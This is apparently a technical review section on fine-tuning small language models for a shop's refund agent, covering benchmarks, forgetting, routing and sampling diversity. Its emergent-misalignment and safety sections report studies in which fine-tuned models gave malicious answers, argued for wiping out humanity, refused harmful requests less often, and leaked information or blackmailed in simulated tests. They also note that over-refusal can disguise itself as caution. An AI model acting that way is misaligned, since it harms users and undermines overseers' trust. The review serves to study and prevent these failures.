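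Small models have more trouble when a job takes several turns. *TinyLLM* (Haque, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) compared seven existing models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool calling.

| Model | Overall | Multi-turn tasks |
|---|---|---|
| xLAM-2-3B | 65.7% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.0% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.5% | 16.9% |
| xLAM-2-1B | 54.0% | 8.4% |
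| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.8% | 1.4% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 19.7% | 0% |
| TinyAgent-1.1B | 19.7% | 0% |

The xLAM models are specialised for tool calling. The 3-billion-parameter version beat the larger general-purpose Qwen3-4B by 20 points on multi-turn tasks, although the two were close overall. But the 1-billion-parameter version did worse than Qwen3-1.7B, so specialisation didn't make up for very small size. TinyAgent, which was also built for agents, completed none of the multi-turn tasks. Haque and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning themselves and called their first results "not particularly impressive".

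Small differences between models in this kind of test should be treated with caution. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* shows that scores on the same leaderboard can change substantially with the random seed, the conversation template or how the test handles earlier turns.

Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, measured the per-step error rates of 15 general-purpose open-weight models on two long tasks. In one, the agent kept a running total as items were added to or removed from an order. In the other, it had to choose tool calls, including address changes and refunds, for a customer with five orders. Each model attempted each task 15 times at temperature zero, for 150 steps. The last column of the table gives the chance of getting four tool calls right in a row, calculated from the measured error rates.

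| Model | Running total: one error in | Tool calls: one error in | Four correct tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 50 steps | 12 steps | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82 steps | 14 steps | 75% |
| Qwen3 8B | 500 steps | 19 steps | 81% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 2,000 steps | 82 steps | 95% |

The largest model was the most reliable on both tasks, but larger models weren't always more reliable. On tool calls, the 3-billion-parameter Ministral 3 was about as reliable as Qwen3 8B. The task mattered as much as the model, since even the best model made about 25 times as many errors on tool calls as on running totals.

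The tools returned only "ok", so the agent had to keep track of every change to the account. A real refund agent can look up the current order, which should make the task easier. The estimates are also rough because there were only 15 attempts. For the best model on tool calls, the 95% confidence interval runs from one error in about 50 steps to one in about 150.

Siraj and Barbati did not fine-tune any of these models, but their results show that training would have to remove more than four in five of Llama 3.2 3B's tool-call errors for it to match the largest model.

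### Comparisons with leading commercial models

*Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned model with only 350 million parameters outperformed ChatGPT and Claude at tool calling, even though both were prompted to reason step by step. The researchers argue that a large model's general training interferes with precise tool use. The result supports fine-tuning but doesn't establish that explanation, and the commercial models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

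Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026) used much newer models in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*. They tested Belcak and colleagues' proposal on a home-automation system already in use, with 280 test cases covering five kinds of model call. They compared seven models running on local hardware with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. None of the models had extra training for the job.

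| Kind of call | Gemma4 E4B | Gemma4 26B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the user's intent | 91.7% | 91.7% | 80.6% | 94.4% |
| Classify a home-control request | 96.4% | 96.4% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Choose devices and actions | 81.9% | 94.8% | 93.1% | 99.1% |
| Plan a pipeline of agents | 50.0% | 88.0% | 82.0% | 84.0% |
| Write code for the agents | 80.0% | 80.0% | 94.0% | 100% |

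The best all-round local model, Gemma4 26B, was statistically indistinguishable from both commercial models on every kind of call except writing code. But the test of choosing actions had too few cases to determine whether the models really differ at that task. Gemma4 26B and Sonnet 5 differed on five of the 116 cases, and Sonnet 5 was right in all five.

This local model also has more parameters (26 billion) than what Belcak and colleagues call small, although it uses only about 4 billion of them for each token. Gemma4 E4B, which is closer to their definition, matched the commercial models at classification but did much worse at choosing actions and planning. These results strongly support using small models without fine-tuning to sort tickets, but offer much weaker support for using them to carry out requests.

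Total accuracy also didn't show how often a model made the dangerous error of acting when it should have done nothing. When users asked for devices that the site didn't have, Gemma4 E2B switched on or changed something in 87.2% of cases. The smallest Qwen model never made this error, but only because it returned an empty list for all 116 requests, including those it should have carried out. A refund agent could also appear cautious by refusing everyone, so the shop should measure wrong refunds and wrong refusals separately.

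Neither kind of study compares a fine-tuned small model with a leading commercial model of 2026 on the same narrow job. Laskar and colleagues fine-tuned small models but compared them only with other Qwen models, and Kasnesis and colleagues included recent commercial models but did no fine-tuning. Sharma and Mehta (2025) favour small models in their survey, *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, but recommend large ones for questions that need wide knowledge and for safety-critical decisions on unfamiliar cases. For the shop, unfamiliar cases would include complaints that its policy doesn't cover.

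### Consistency before and after training

Few studies measure repeated runs before and after fine-tuning. *User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale* (2026) reports that training on generated conversations raised pass^k in every domain it tested. Success was most consistent across repeated attempts in complicated domains such as telecoms support, where the agent must track what has already changed. *CAST* (2026) used pass^4 to compare trained Qwen3 agents with their base models on customer-service tasks.

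A shop wants a higher pass^k, but an increase doesn't prove that the agent has become more repeatable. Suppose an agent gets 40 of 100 tickets right on every run and always gets the other 60 wrong. If training raises the first group to 60 and the agent still always gets the rest wrong, pass^4 rises from 40% to 60% with no change in repeatability. To distinguish better accuracy from better repeatability, the shop would also need to count the tickets on which the agent's decision varies between runs.

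*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) asked four fine-tuned and four base models the same medical exam questions ten times each, at three temperatures, and recorded consistency separately from correctness. A company could test its own model this way before and after fine-tuning, using saved tickets that it left out of the training data. It should run both versions on the same server setup, since batching can also affect consistency.

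In theory, successful training should make an agent more consistent, because it increases the probability of the right decision relative to the alternatives. But this has to hold for new tickets as well as the training examples, and so far there is little direct evidence of how reliably it does.

### Data, format and cost

As a rule of thumb, Belcak and colleagues suggest 10,000 to 100,000 examples for fine-tuning a small model. Sharma and Mehta suggest 10,000 to 50,000 records of successful agent runs. A shop with 10,000 tickets a month could collect the minimum in about a month, though it would have to remove customers' personal data first.

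Simpler changes may need fewer training examples. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025) trained models to reply in a conversational tone, using between 100 and 9,000 question-and-answer pairs. Fine-tuning produced the intended tone, which prompting alone didn't, and also brought the replies closer in meaning to the expected ones. But tone affects every reply, so every example teaches it. If only 20 tickets in 10,000 involve a faulty item returned after the deadline, the model has very few examples of that exception to learn from, and the shop would have to collect or write more.

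A dataset can also contain fewer distinct examples than its size suggests. Laskar and colleagues removed 58.5% of the Glaive data because those examples were nearly identical to others. If near-duplicates appear in both the training data and the test, the model can score well by memorizing them.

Fine-tuning can teach a model to use the right format, but structured output is often easier. It blocks any token that would break the required format, so the model can return only a valid tool call, but it doesn't ensure that the model makes the right decision. In the home-automation test, models made 70 calls in response to impossible requests, and 53 of those calls named a real device that the user hadn't asked for. Restricting the output to valid device names would not have blocked those 53 calls. The shop can use structured output for the format and reserve its training examples for the decisions.

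According to Belcak and colleagues, fine-tuning a small model takes only a few GPU-hours, and running a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion. They acknowledge that the saving depends on the operator. A provider keeps a general model busy with many customers' requests, whereas a shop's private model may sit idle for much of the day and still need staff to maintain it.

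Failures also reduce the saving from using a smaller model. On the running-total task, Siraj and Barbati found that a model with 3 billion parameters used about a tenth of the energy of the largest model for each completed job of 20 steps. At 100 steps, a model with 1.7 billion parameters used almost four times as much energy per completed job as one with 8 billion, because so many of its attempts failed. Their calculation assumes that the agent can try again after a failure. But a shop loses money each time its agent wrongly pays a refund, so even on short jobs a few extra errors could cost more than the smaller model saves on computation.

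The shop also has to keep the model up to date. If it shortens the refund period from 30 days to 14, it can change one line in a prompted model's instructions. A fine-tuned model may keep applying the old rule until the shop retrains it on new examples, and retraining can change other results too. *ReFIne* (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning model three times using the same method. The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems was 74.5%, 79.8% and 83.0%, although the three versions stayed within 0.7 points of each other on a harder set. So the shop should rerun all its saved tickets after each retraining, including those the policy change shouldn't affect.

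## Experiments on what narrow fine-tuning damages

Rerunning saved tickets after retraining shows whether the agent still handles refunds correctly, but not how the training changed its other behaviour. Experiments outside the trained task have found fine-tuned models that lost skills, refused harmful requests less reliably and, in some cases, gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. A specialised model may also make confident decisions on tickets unlike any in its training data.

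### Lost skills

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at things it used to do well, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This happens because the model uses the same weights for many tasks. Suppose a tiny model has two weights, a and b, both equal to 1. Its output for refunds is a + b, which should be 4, and its output for another task is a, which should stay at 1. Training on refunds raises both weights equally until each is 2, which makes the refund output correct and the other output wrong. Setting a to 1 and b to 3 would solve both tasks, but training favours that solution only if it also includes examples of the other task.

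LoRA, which trains a small addition to fixed weights, usually causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained Llama-2-7B on programming or mathematics and then gave it three tests of common sense and school science. After training on programming, the model averaged 41.4% on these tests with full fine-tuning and 50.9% with LoRA at rank 64. After long training on mathematics, the averages were almost equal, at 55.9% with full fine-tuning and 56.7% with LoRA.

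LoRA also learned less programming at low ranks. The model solved 35.8% of test problems at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64, compared with 49.7% after full fine-tuning. At rank 256, LoRA matched full fine-tuning and still forgot less. Laskar and colleagues found that LoRA scored higher than full fine-tuning on tool calls, so a refund agent may not need a high rank. The LoRA models also wrote a wider range of programs than the fully fine-tuned ones. That variety would matter for the wording of the shop's replies but not for its decisions.

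Training few parameters doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) confirmed that LoRA causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, even when both fit the new task equally well. But it also found that LoRA can cause more forgetting if the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is too high.

The damage also depends on whether the training is supervised or uses reinforcement learning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with different settings, on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. They compared the best trade-offs each method reached between performance on the new task and on six unrelated tests. Scores on the unrelated tests hardly changed as the model improved through reinforcement learning, but they fell with supervised training. On tool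 use, they fell fastest as the supervised model approached its highest accuracy.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could predict forgetting from how far training had moved the model's probabilities on the new task. They measured this with the KL divergence:

KL = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

pᵢ is the original model's probability for output i, and qᵢ is the fine-tuned model's. In the earlier example of the late refund request, the divergence is 0.2 after one update, 1.1 after five, when the agent refuses 88% of the time, and 3.7 once it refuses 99.5% of the time. Most of the movement therefore comes after the model has already learned the right decision. If forgetting follows the same pattern, the shop could stop training early and lower the temperature to do the rest. At 0.2, the agent with five updates would refuse more than 99.99% of the time.

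That suggestion is untested, and the divergence predicts forgetting less well in language models than in the small image classifier that Shenfeld and colleagues also studied. A curve based on the divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in the classifier.

Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities less because it trains on the model's own attempts, which are already fairly likely, whereas supervised examples may be worded in ways the model would rarely produce. When Shenfeld and colleagues used a reinforcement-trained model's outputs as supervised examples, the new model forgot no more than the reinforcement-trained one. So the shop might reduce forgetting by having the model attempt old tickets and training it on the attempts that staff accept. This costs less than reinforcement learning, but it can't teach the model a decision that never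 appears in its attempts.

Penalizing changes to the weights also reduces forgetting. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) tested a penalty that mainly protects the weights most important to the old tasks. It preserved about 4 percentage points of accuracy that ordinary LoRA lost, but stronger penalties made the model learn the new task more slowly or less well.

A shop doesn't need its refund agent to write Python, so it can accept losing that ability to fine-tuning. Losing the ability to follow new instructions would be serious, so when the shop tests the agent outside its task, it should include altered policies as well as general questions.

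### Weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning can undo part of a model's training to refuse harmful requests, even when the training examples are harmless. They trained two models for one pass on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They then sent each model 330 harmful instructions at temperature zero and had GPT-4 score the replies. The table shows the share of replies that received the worst score.

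| Model | Before Alpaca | After Alpaca | Before Dolly | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have lost the effects of their safety training, or that training for helpfulness works against it. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, so using smaller steps and larger batches is one remedy.

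They also mixed in safety examples, which pair a harmful request with a refusal. Adding 250 of these to Alpaca reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful share from 31.8% to 21.8%. The share was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, so adding more soon stopped helping, and no amount tested restored the original 5.5%. Safety examples helped more against deliberate attacks. Training on 100 harmful examples raised the share to 91.8%, and adding 100 safety examples lowered it to 23.0%.

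These models are now old, but the problem has persisted in some later ones. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on school mathematics substantially weakened safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than harmful data did. The paper's own training method preserved safety much better but seems to reduce accuracy somewhat. In a related test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.5% on school mathematics with this method and 72.5% with ordinary LoRA. None of these is a leading model of 2026.

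The refund agent's training data would look more like the data in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), which trained models on apparently harmless agent tasks. The trained agents became more willing to carry out harmful tasks. Starting an agent's response with a suitable prefix made it refuse those tasks again. This works without retraining because the model continues from whatever text its response already contains.

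Some providers now test for this damage before a customer can use a fine-tuned model. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each finished model in 13 categories of harmful output, including hate, self-harm and illicit advice, and blocks it if too many answers in a category fail. Microsoft screens the training data and also tests the finished model. The test matters more here, because a screen for harmful examples would flag nothing in Alpaca.

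These checks look for prohibited content but don't test whether an agent follows the shop's refund policy, and OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations as well. The checks can also change. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reports that a model failed after training on the same data and settings that had passed earlier. A reply says OpenAI had fixed the problem. This is one person's account, but a shop that retrains often should allow time for such failures.

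A team that trains an open-weight model has no such check unless it builds one. It should also test more than one training run. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study of 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, found that small changes in the procedure can lead to different safety results.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, in a paper that later appeared in *Nature*, that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code led it to give harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. The fine-tuned model suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, for example, and argued for wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

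This misalignment differs from weaker refusals because it appears when the user hasn't asked for anything harmful. It affects only a minority of answers. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model, Betley and colleagues reported a rate of 4.7%. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) repeated the procedure and found 6.6% of coherent answers misaligned, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.3% to 10.1%.

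Controlled comparisons suggest that training on harmful answers, rather than narrow training itself, causes broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. Only the incorrect answers produced broad misalignment, and subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers also produced it, so the model doesn't need bad answers to copy.

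Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, ran a broader comparison with eight open-weight models and 13 harmful datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and these controls showed almost no misalignment. They excluded test questions from the training domain, because a model trained to give bad medical advice hasn't generalised if it only gives more of it. They measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and found that models with the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in how they misbehaved.

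### Why a narrow flaw spreads

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to personas, or characters, that a model learns from its original training text. A model trained on many stories about villains can predict how a villain would answer. Strengthening that persona lowers the training loss by making insecure code more likely, but it also makes the villain's other behaviour more likely.

To test this, they compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern associated with toxic characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models, which is good evidence that the pattern helps cause the behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar patterns in four open-weight models and traced them to web pages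 about villains, domination and harmful acts. Strengthening a single pattern made up to 62% of answers misaligned.

Another possible explanation is that the model forgets its safety training, but this can't be the whole cause, because Wang and colleagues got about the same result from supervised training on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Other researchers argue that training reaches a generally harmful model more easily than one that is harmful only when writing code. Domingues and colleagues point out that each explanation rests on different models and data, which makes them hard to test against each other.

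The effects of narrow fine-tuning also depend on the starting model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would draw misaligned answers afterward. An operator who fine-tunes two base models on the same dataset may therefore get different results.

### Remedies during training

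*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B. One adds a penalty, measured by KL divergence, for moving the model's probabilities away from the original model's. Another, persona steering, adds the "evil" pattern during training so that the weights are less likely to change in that direction, and removes it afterwards. Inoculation prompting similarly trains the model with the instruction "You are an evil, malicious assistant" and leaves it out later.

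The simplest remedy is to add general instruction examples equal to 5% of the training data. Kaczér and colleagues chose these examples either at random or by selecting answers to which deliberately misaligned models assigned a much lower probability than the original model did. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to general questions after training on each subject.

| Training | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
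|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Good answers | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Harmful answers, no remedy | 4.0% | 25.3% | 19.8% | 26.3% |
| KL penalty | 0.4% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Persona steering | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.9% | 16.5% | 9.8% | 17.9% |
| 5% random general data | 0.6% | 2.3% | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| 5% selected general data | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.3% |

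Persona steering reduced misalignment by about 97% on average, and selected data reduced it by about 94%. Each figure comes from one training run, so small differences are weak evidence that one remedy works better than another. The code results look less clear-cut than the others, because even good code left some misaligned answers and raised the share of incoherent answers from 1% to 11%.

The remedies differ more in what they prevent the model from learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained the model on algebra with the operators' meanings swapped. Ordinary training reached 30% to 38% accuracy, but training with the KL penalty reached only 0% or 1%. A shop whose rules contradict a model's defaults could have the same trouble with the penalty. Persona steering failed with reinforcement learning. A smaller Qwen model improved from 66% to 91% on school mathematics without steering, but did not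 improve when steering was used. Mixing in general data did no such harm. For a shop with 10,000 training tickets, adding 5% general data means adding only 500 examples.

The evidence on inoculation is mixed. Kaczér and colleagues found it effective in a model with 32 billion parameters but weak in the one with 7 billion. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a related remedy applied before fine-tuning cut misalignment outside the training domain from 41% to 17%, about as much as inoculation prompting did. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that mixing in examples of the model describing itself usually worked better than inoculation or ordinary general data. At the highest dose, these self-descriptions increased the number of training examples by 50%.

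Further training can also repair a damaged model, though perhaps less easily than it first seemed. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated misalignment in GPT-4o with about 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports a rapid recovery, but attributes most of it to differences in answer length. Once the lengths matched, the models could again move back and forth between aligned and misaligned behaviour. An operator who finds this damage would do better to correct the data and retrain from the original model.

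### How far this applies to business data

In the insecure-code experiment, every answer in the training data was harmful and the harm was never disclosed. The answers in a shop's old tickets are mostly honest and correct, so the controls with good answers are a better guide for the shop. Their results suggest that emergent misalignment is unlikely after careful training on refund decisions.

Some errors in the data probably don't change this. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. If staff wrongly decided 10% of late requests, the shop's data would be below both figures. But these aren't safe limits, because the internal pattern linked to toxic characters had already strengthened at 5%, before any misaligned answers appeared. Other researchers have also changed models' behaviour with much smaller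 shares of bad data.

The kind of error also matters. Training an agent on honest mistakes in counting days is very different from training it on bad medical advice. If a company's staff routinely misled customers to avoid paying valid claims, its data would be much closer to the harmful datasets. I haven't seen that case tested, but the persona explanation gives a reason to worry about it.

Fine-tuning on even harmless tool-use data may have side effects. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on several sets of tool calls and put it in simulated situations that tempt an agent to leak information or blackmail someone. The model did so 15.5% of the time after training on synthetic benign examples and 7.3% after training on ToolACE, one of the public datasets that Laskar and colleagues used. Both rates were higher than the original model's. The situations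 are artificial, and an agent that can only refund, refuse or hand over has few ways to act like this, but the result is still a good reason to limit the agent's tools rather than rely on clean data alone.

A small test can easily miss rare damage. If 1% of a model's answers are misaligned, an engineer who reads 24 answers has a 79% chance of seeing no misaligned ones, and would need to read about 300 to lower that chance to 5%. The engineer should also ask some of the questions inside the agent's normal prompt. Domingues and colleagues cite research in which treated models passed standard tests but misbehaved when the context resembled their training data.

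### Tickets outside the training range

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle caught fire and damaged the kitchen, and asks for the price of the kettle back. The shop would want a member of staff to handle this. But if every ticket passed to staff in the training data involved more than $100, the most similar examples are refunds for faulty kettles, and the agent may give "refund" a probability of 99%. The probabilities add up to 100% even when the ticket is unlike anything in the training data, so a high probability doesn't show that the agent was trained on similar tickets.

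Few studies have directly tested specialised agents on such tickets, and the closest evidence comes from questions that a model should decline to answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) collected 20 datasets of such questions, including some with false premises or missing information. Training models to reason made their answers more accurate but left them worse at declining, and larger models were no better at declining than smaller ones. An agent's accuracy on ordinary tickets is therefore a poor guide to whether it will recognise a ticket it shouldn't decide.

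*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about things that don't exist and finds that their responses predict how they handle real but rare things. The shop could use this method by writing tickets about invented warranty schemes or discount codes and counting how often the agent hands those tickets over.

Developers can also train a model to decline questions it can't answer. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which developers find out which questions the model answers correctly, then train it to answer those and say it doesn't know the rest. The trained model may decline too often or still invent answers. The shop should count both errors, because unnecessary refusals send easy tickets to staff and invented answers lead to wrong payouts.

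*Act or Escalate?* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to choose between acting and handing over by comparing their expected costs. The prompt stated how accurate the model's predictions were on the task, and the model multiplied the chance of an error by the error's cost relative to a handover. For example, if a wrong refund costs ten times as much as a handover, the agent should act when it is 95% accurate, because the expected cost is 0.5 handovers, and hand over when it is 85% accurate, because the expected cost is 1.5. After training, the model made the right choice essentially every time, including on a dataset it hadn't trained on.

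When the researchers removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, the model made up its own, and its share of correct choices fell to about 84%, because it had learned to use a reliable estimate but not to produce one. The shop can calculate such estimates from its records for familiar types of ticket, but not for a new type, such as a report of a burning kettle. Its code would have to treat a missing estimate as a reason to hand the ticket over, and it would need a way to recognise new types of ticket that doesn't rely on the agent's own confidence.

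## Experiments that divide work between models

When a refund agent gets a ticket unlike its training data, it can pass the ticket to a more general model instead of to staff. The shop could use a narrow model for ordinary refund decisions and a general one for open-ended complaints and the wording of replies. Greedy decoding and narrow training make decisions more consistent, but they also make replies more alike and can weaken the model's other skills. With two models, the shop can use greedy decoding and narrow training for the decision alone.

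A high temperature seems the obvious setting for the creative model, but in experiments it adds little variety.

### Temperature and creative variety

*Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2-Chat 70B on the prompt "Write a story" at seven temperatures between almost 0 and 2. Thirty-six people rated 31 of the stories on five-point scales. Novelty rose by about 0.3 points for each unit of temperature, or only about 0.6 points across the whole range. The stories also became about 0.5 points harder to follow. The study was small and used one prompt and a model that is now old.

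Very low temperatures reduced variety. At the lowest setting, the model could produce only two different stories. But the wording already varied a lot at a temperature of 0.33, and raising the temperature above 1 added little variety.

A newer test had a similar result. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted 990 of GPT-4o's ideas into categories at each temperature. It found 22 categories at a temperature of 1 and 23 at 1.5. At 2, the text was often too garbled to sort.

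One explanation is that training has already narrowed the model's answers before anyone sets the temperature. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of this to the people whose ratings developers use to train chat models. They examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct, and found that the raters tended to prefer the more typical one. Training on such ratings makes typical answers more likely. Among answers of equal quality, the trained model's probabilities follow this rule:

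p_trained(y) ∝ p_original(y)^γ, with γ = 1 + α / β

α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose the original model tells one joke 60% of the time and an equally good one 40% of the time. If γ is 3, the trained model tells the first joke 77% of the time.

This resembles lowering the temperature to a third of its value, except that it acts on whole answers. Raising the temperature can't neatly reverse it, because a higher temperature evens out the probabilities at every position in the text, including those where only one token makes sense. That would explain why GPT-4o produced garbled text before it produced many new ideas.

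### Similar answers from different models

Using another company's model may not add much variety either. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each at a temperature of 1. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists on a scale where 1 means the same. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

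Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these scores are hard to interpret because two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, even if their ideas differ. When they compared only answers with different ideas, such as one that describes time as a river and another that describes it as a thief, the median similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so these shared features do not account for all of the effect.

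Neither study compares the models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that most of the paid participants had used a language model. In their own sample of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river, and people might well do the same.

### Getting variety from the prompt

To get more varied answers, Zhang and colleagues ask a model for several at once, each with an estimated probability. A model asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same one each time, but it has to write different jokes when asked for five in a single request with their probabilities. The table shows the average diversity scores in *Verbalized Sampling*, out of 100.

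| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five answers at once | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Most of the gain comes from asking for a list. Adding probabilities to the answers helps less, especially for jokes. Human raters saw more variety in answers with probabilities than in plain lists, but the difference for jokes was small (3.01 against 2.93 on a four-point scale). *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that probabilities gave no advantage over asking for many answers. Writing several answers at once can lower their quality, mainly in smaller models.

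Rewording the request also helps, but it may not produce more ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be sorted. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

The shop's code should pick randomly among the answers, because models are bad at doing so. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes a model that chose the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from the spread the prompt called for. If the shop wants varied replies, it can ask the model for five and have its code pick one at random.

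Another method, described in *Gacha Decoding* (2026), uses one call to draft a short plan at a temperature of 1.2 and a second call to turn the plan into a full answer at the default temperature. The high temperature then affects only the plan, where an odd choice does less damage. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), models that reasoned in a mixture of languages at a temperature of 1 produced about as much variety as models that reasoned in English at a temperature of 2.

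A creative model therefore doesn't need a high temperature. The shop also may not need much variety, since each customer sees only one reply. It probably benefits more from a general model's ability to handle unusual complaints.

### Four ways to divide the work

In a fixed workflow, the programmer assigns each step to a model in advance. The narrow model picks the decision, code checks it and calls the refund tool, and the general model writes the reply. Every ticket follows the same path, so no ticket can go to the wrong model, but the narrow model still decides the unusual ones.

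A classifier can instead read each ticket first and choose a model for it. A simple router of this kind finds the most similar past tickets and picks the model that did best on them. *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (2026) lists other signals a router can use, including a model's assessment of its own answer, its token probabilities and its internal activity. *RouterArena* (2025) notes that OpenAI built a router into GPT-5.

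A cascade starts every ticket on the small model and sends the uncertain ones to another model. Sharma and Mehta outline a version in which the small model answers at temperature zero and reports its uncertainty. The system accepts the output if the uncertainty is below a threshold and the output passes a set of checks. Otherwise, a second small model tries to repair it. After a fixed number of failures, the large model takes over.

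This procedure's retries at temperature zero will mostly reproduce the output that just failed. A cascade also catches only the errors that the small model is unsure about, so if the small model confidently issued a refund for the kettle that caught fire, the case would never reach the large model.

In the fourth design, a large model acts as a planner, breaking the request into parts and calling small specialised models as tools. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* also describes a version in which ordinary code directs the work and every model can be small. A planner suits complaints that need several different actions, but it makes more model calls. *LLMRouter* (2026) includes the cost of every call that splits up a request or combines the results, which is the fair way to compare a planner with a single model.

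### The threshold rule

Most learned routers have two parts, as Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Routing Plateau*. A predictor estimates each model's probability of answering the request correctly, and a selector picks the model with the highest score. If cost matters, the score is:

U = (1 − λ) p − λ c

p is the predicted probability of a correct answer, c is the model's cost on a common scale, and λ is the weight the operator gives to cost. With two models, the router should choose the large one when:

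p_large − p_small > λ / (1 − λ) × (c_large − c_small)

If the large model costs 1, the small one costs 0.05, and λ is 0.05, the threshold is 5 percentage points. A ticket goes to the small model if the predictor predicts 96% for the large model and 93% for the small one, but to the large model if it predicts 92% and 75%.

The rule treats all mistakes as equally bad. A shop that loses more from a wrong refund than from a wrong refusal would need to weight the two errors differently.

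### Routing the refund tickets

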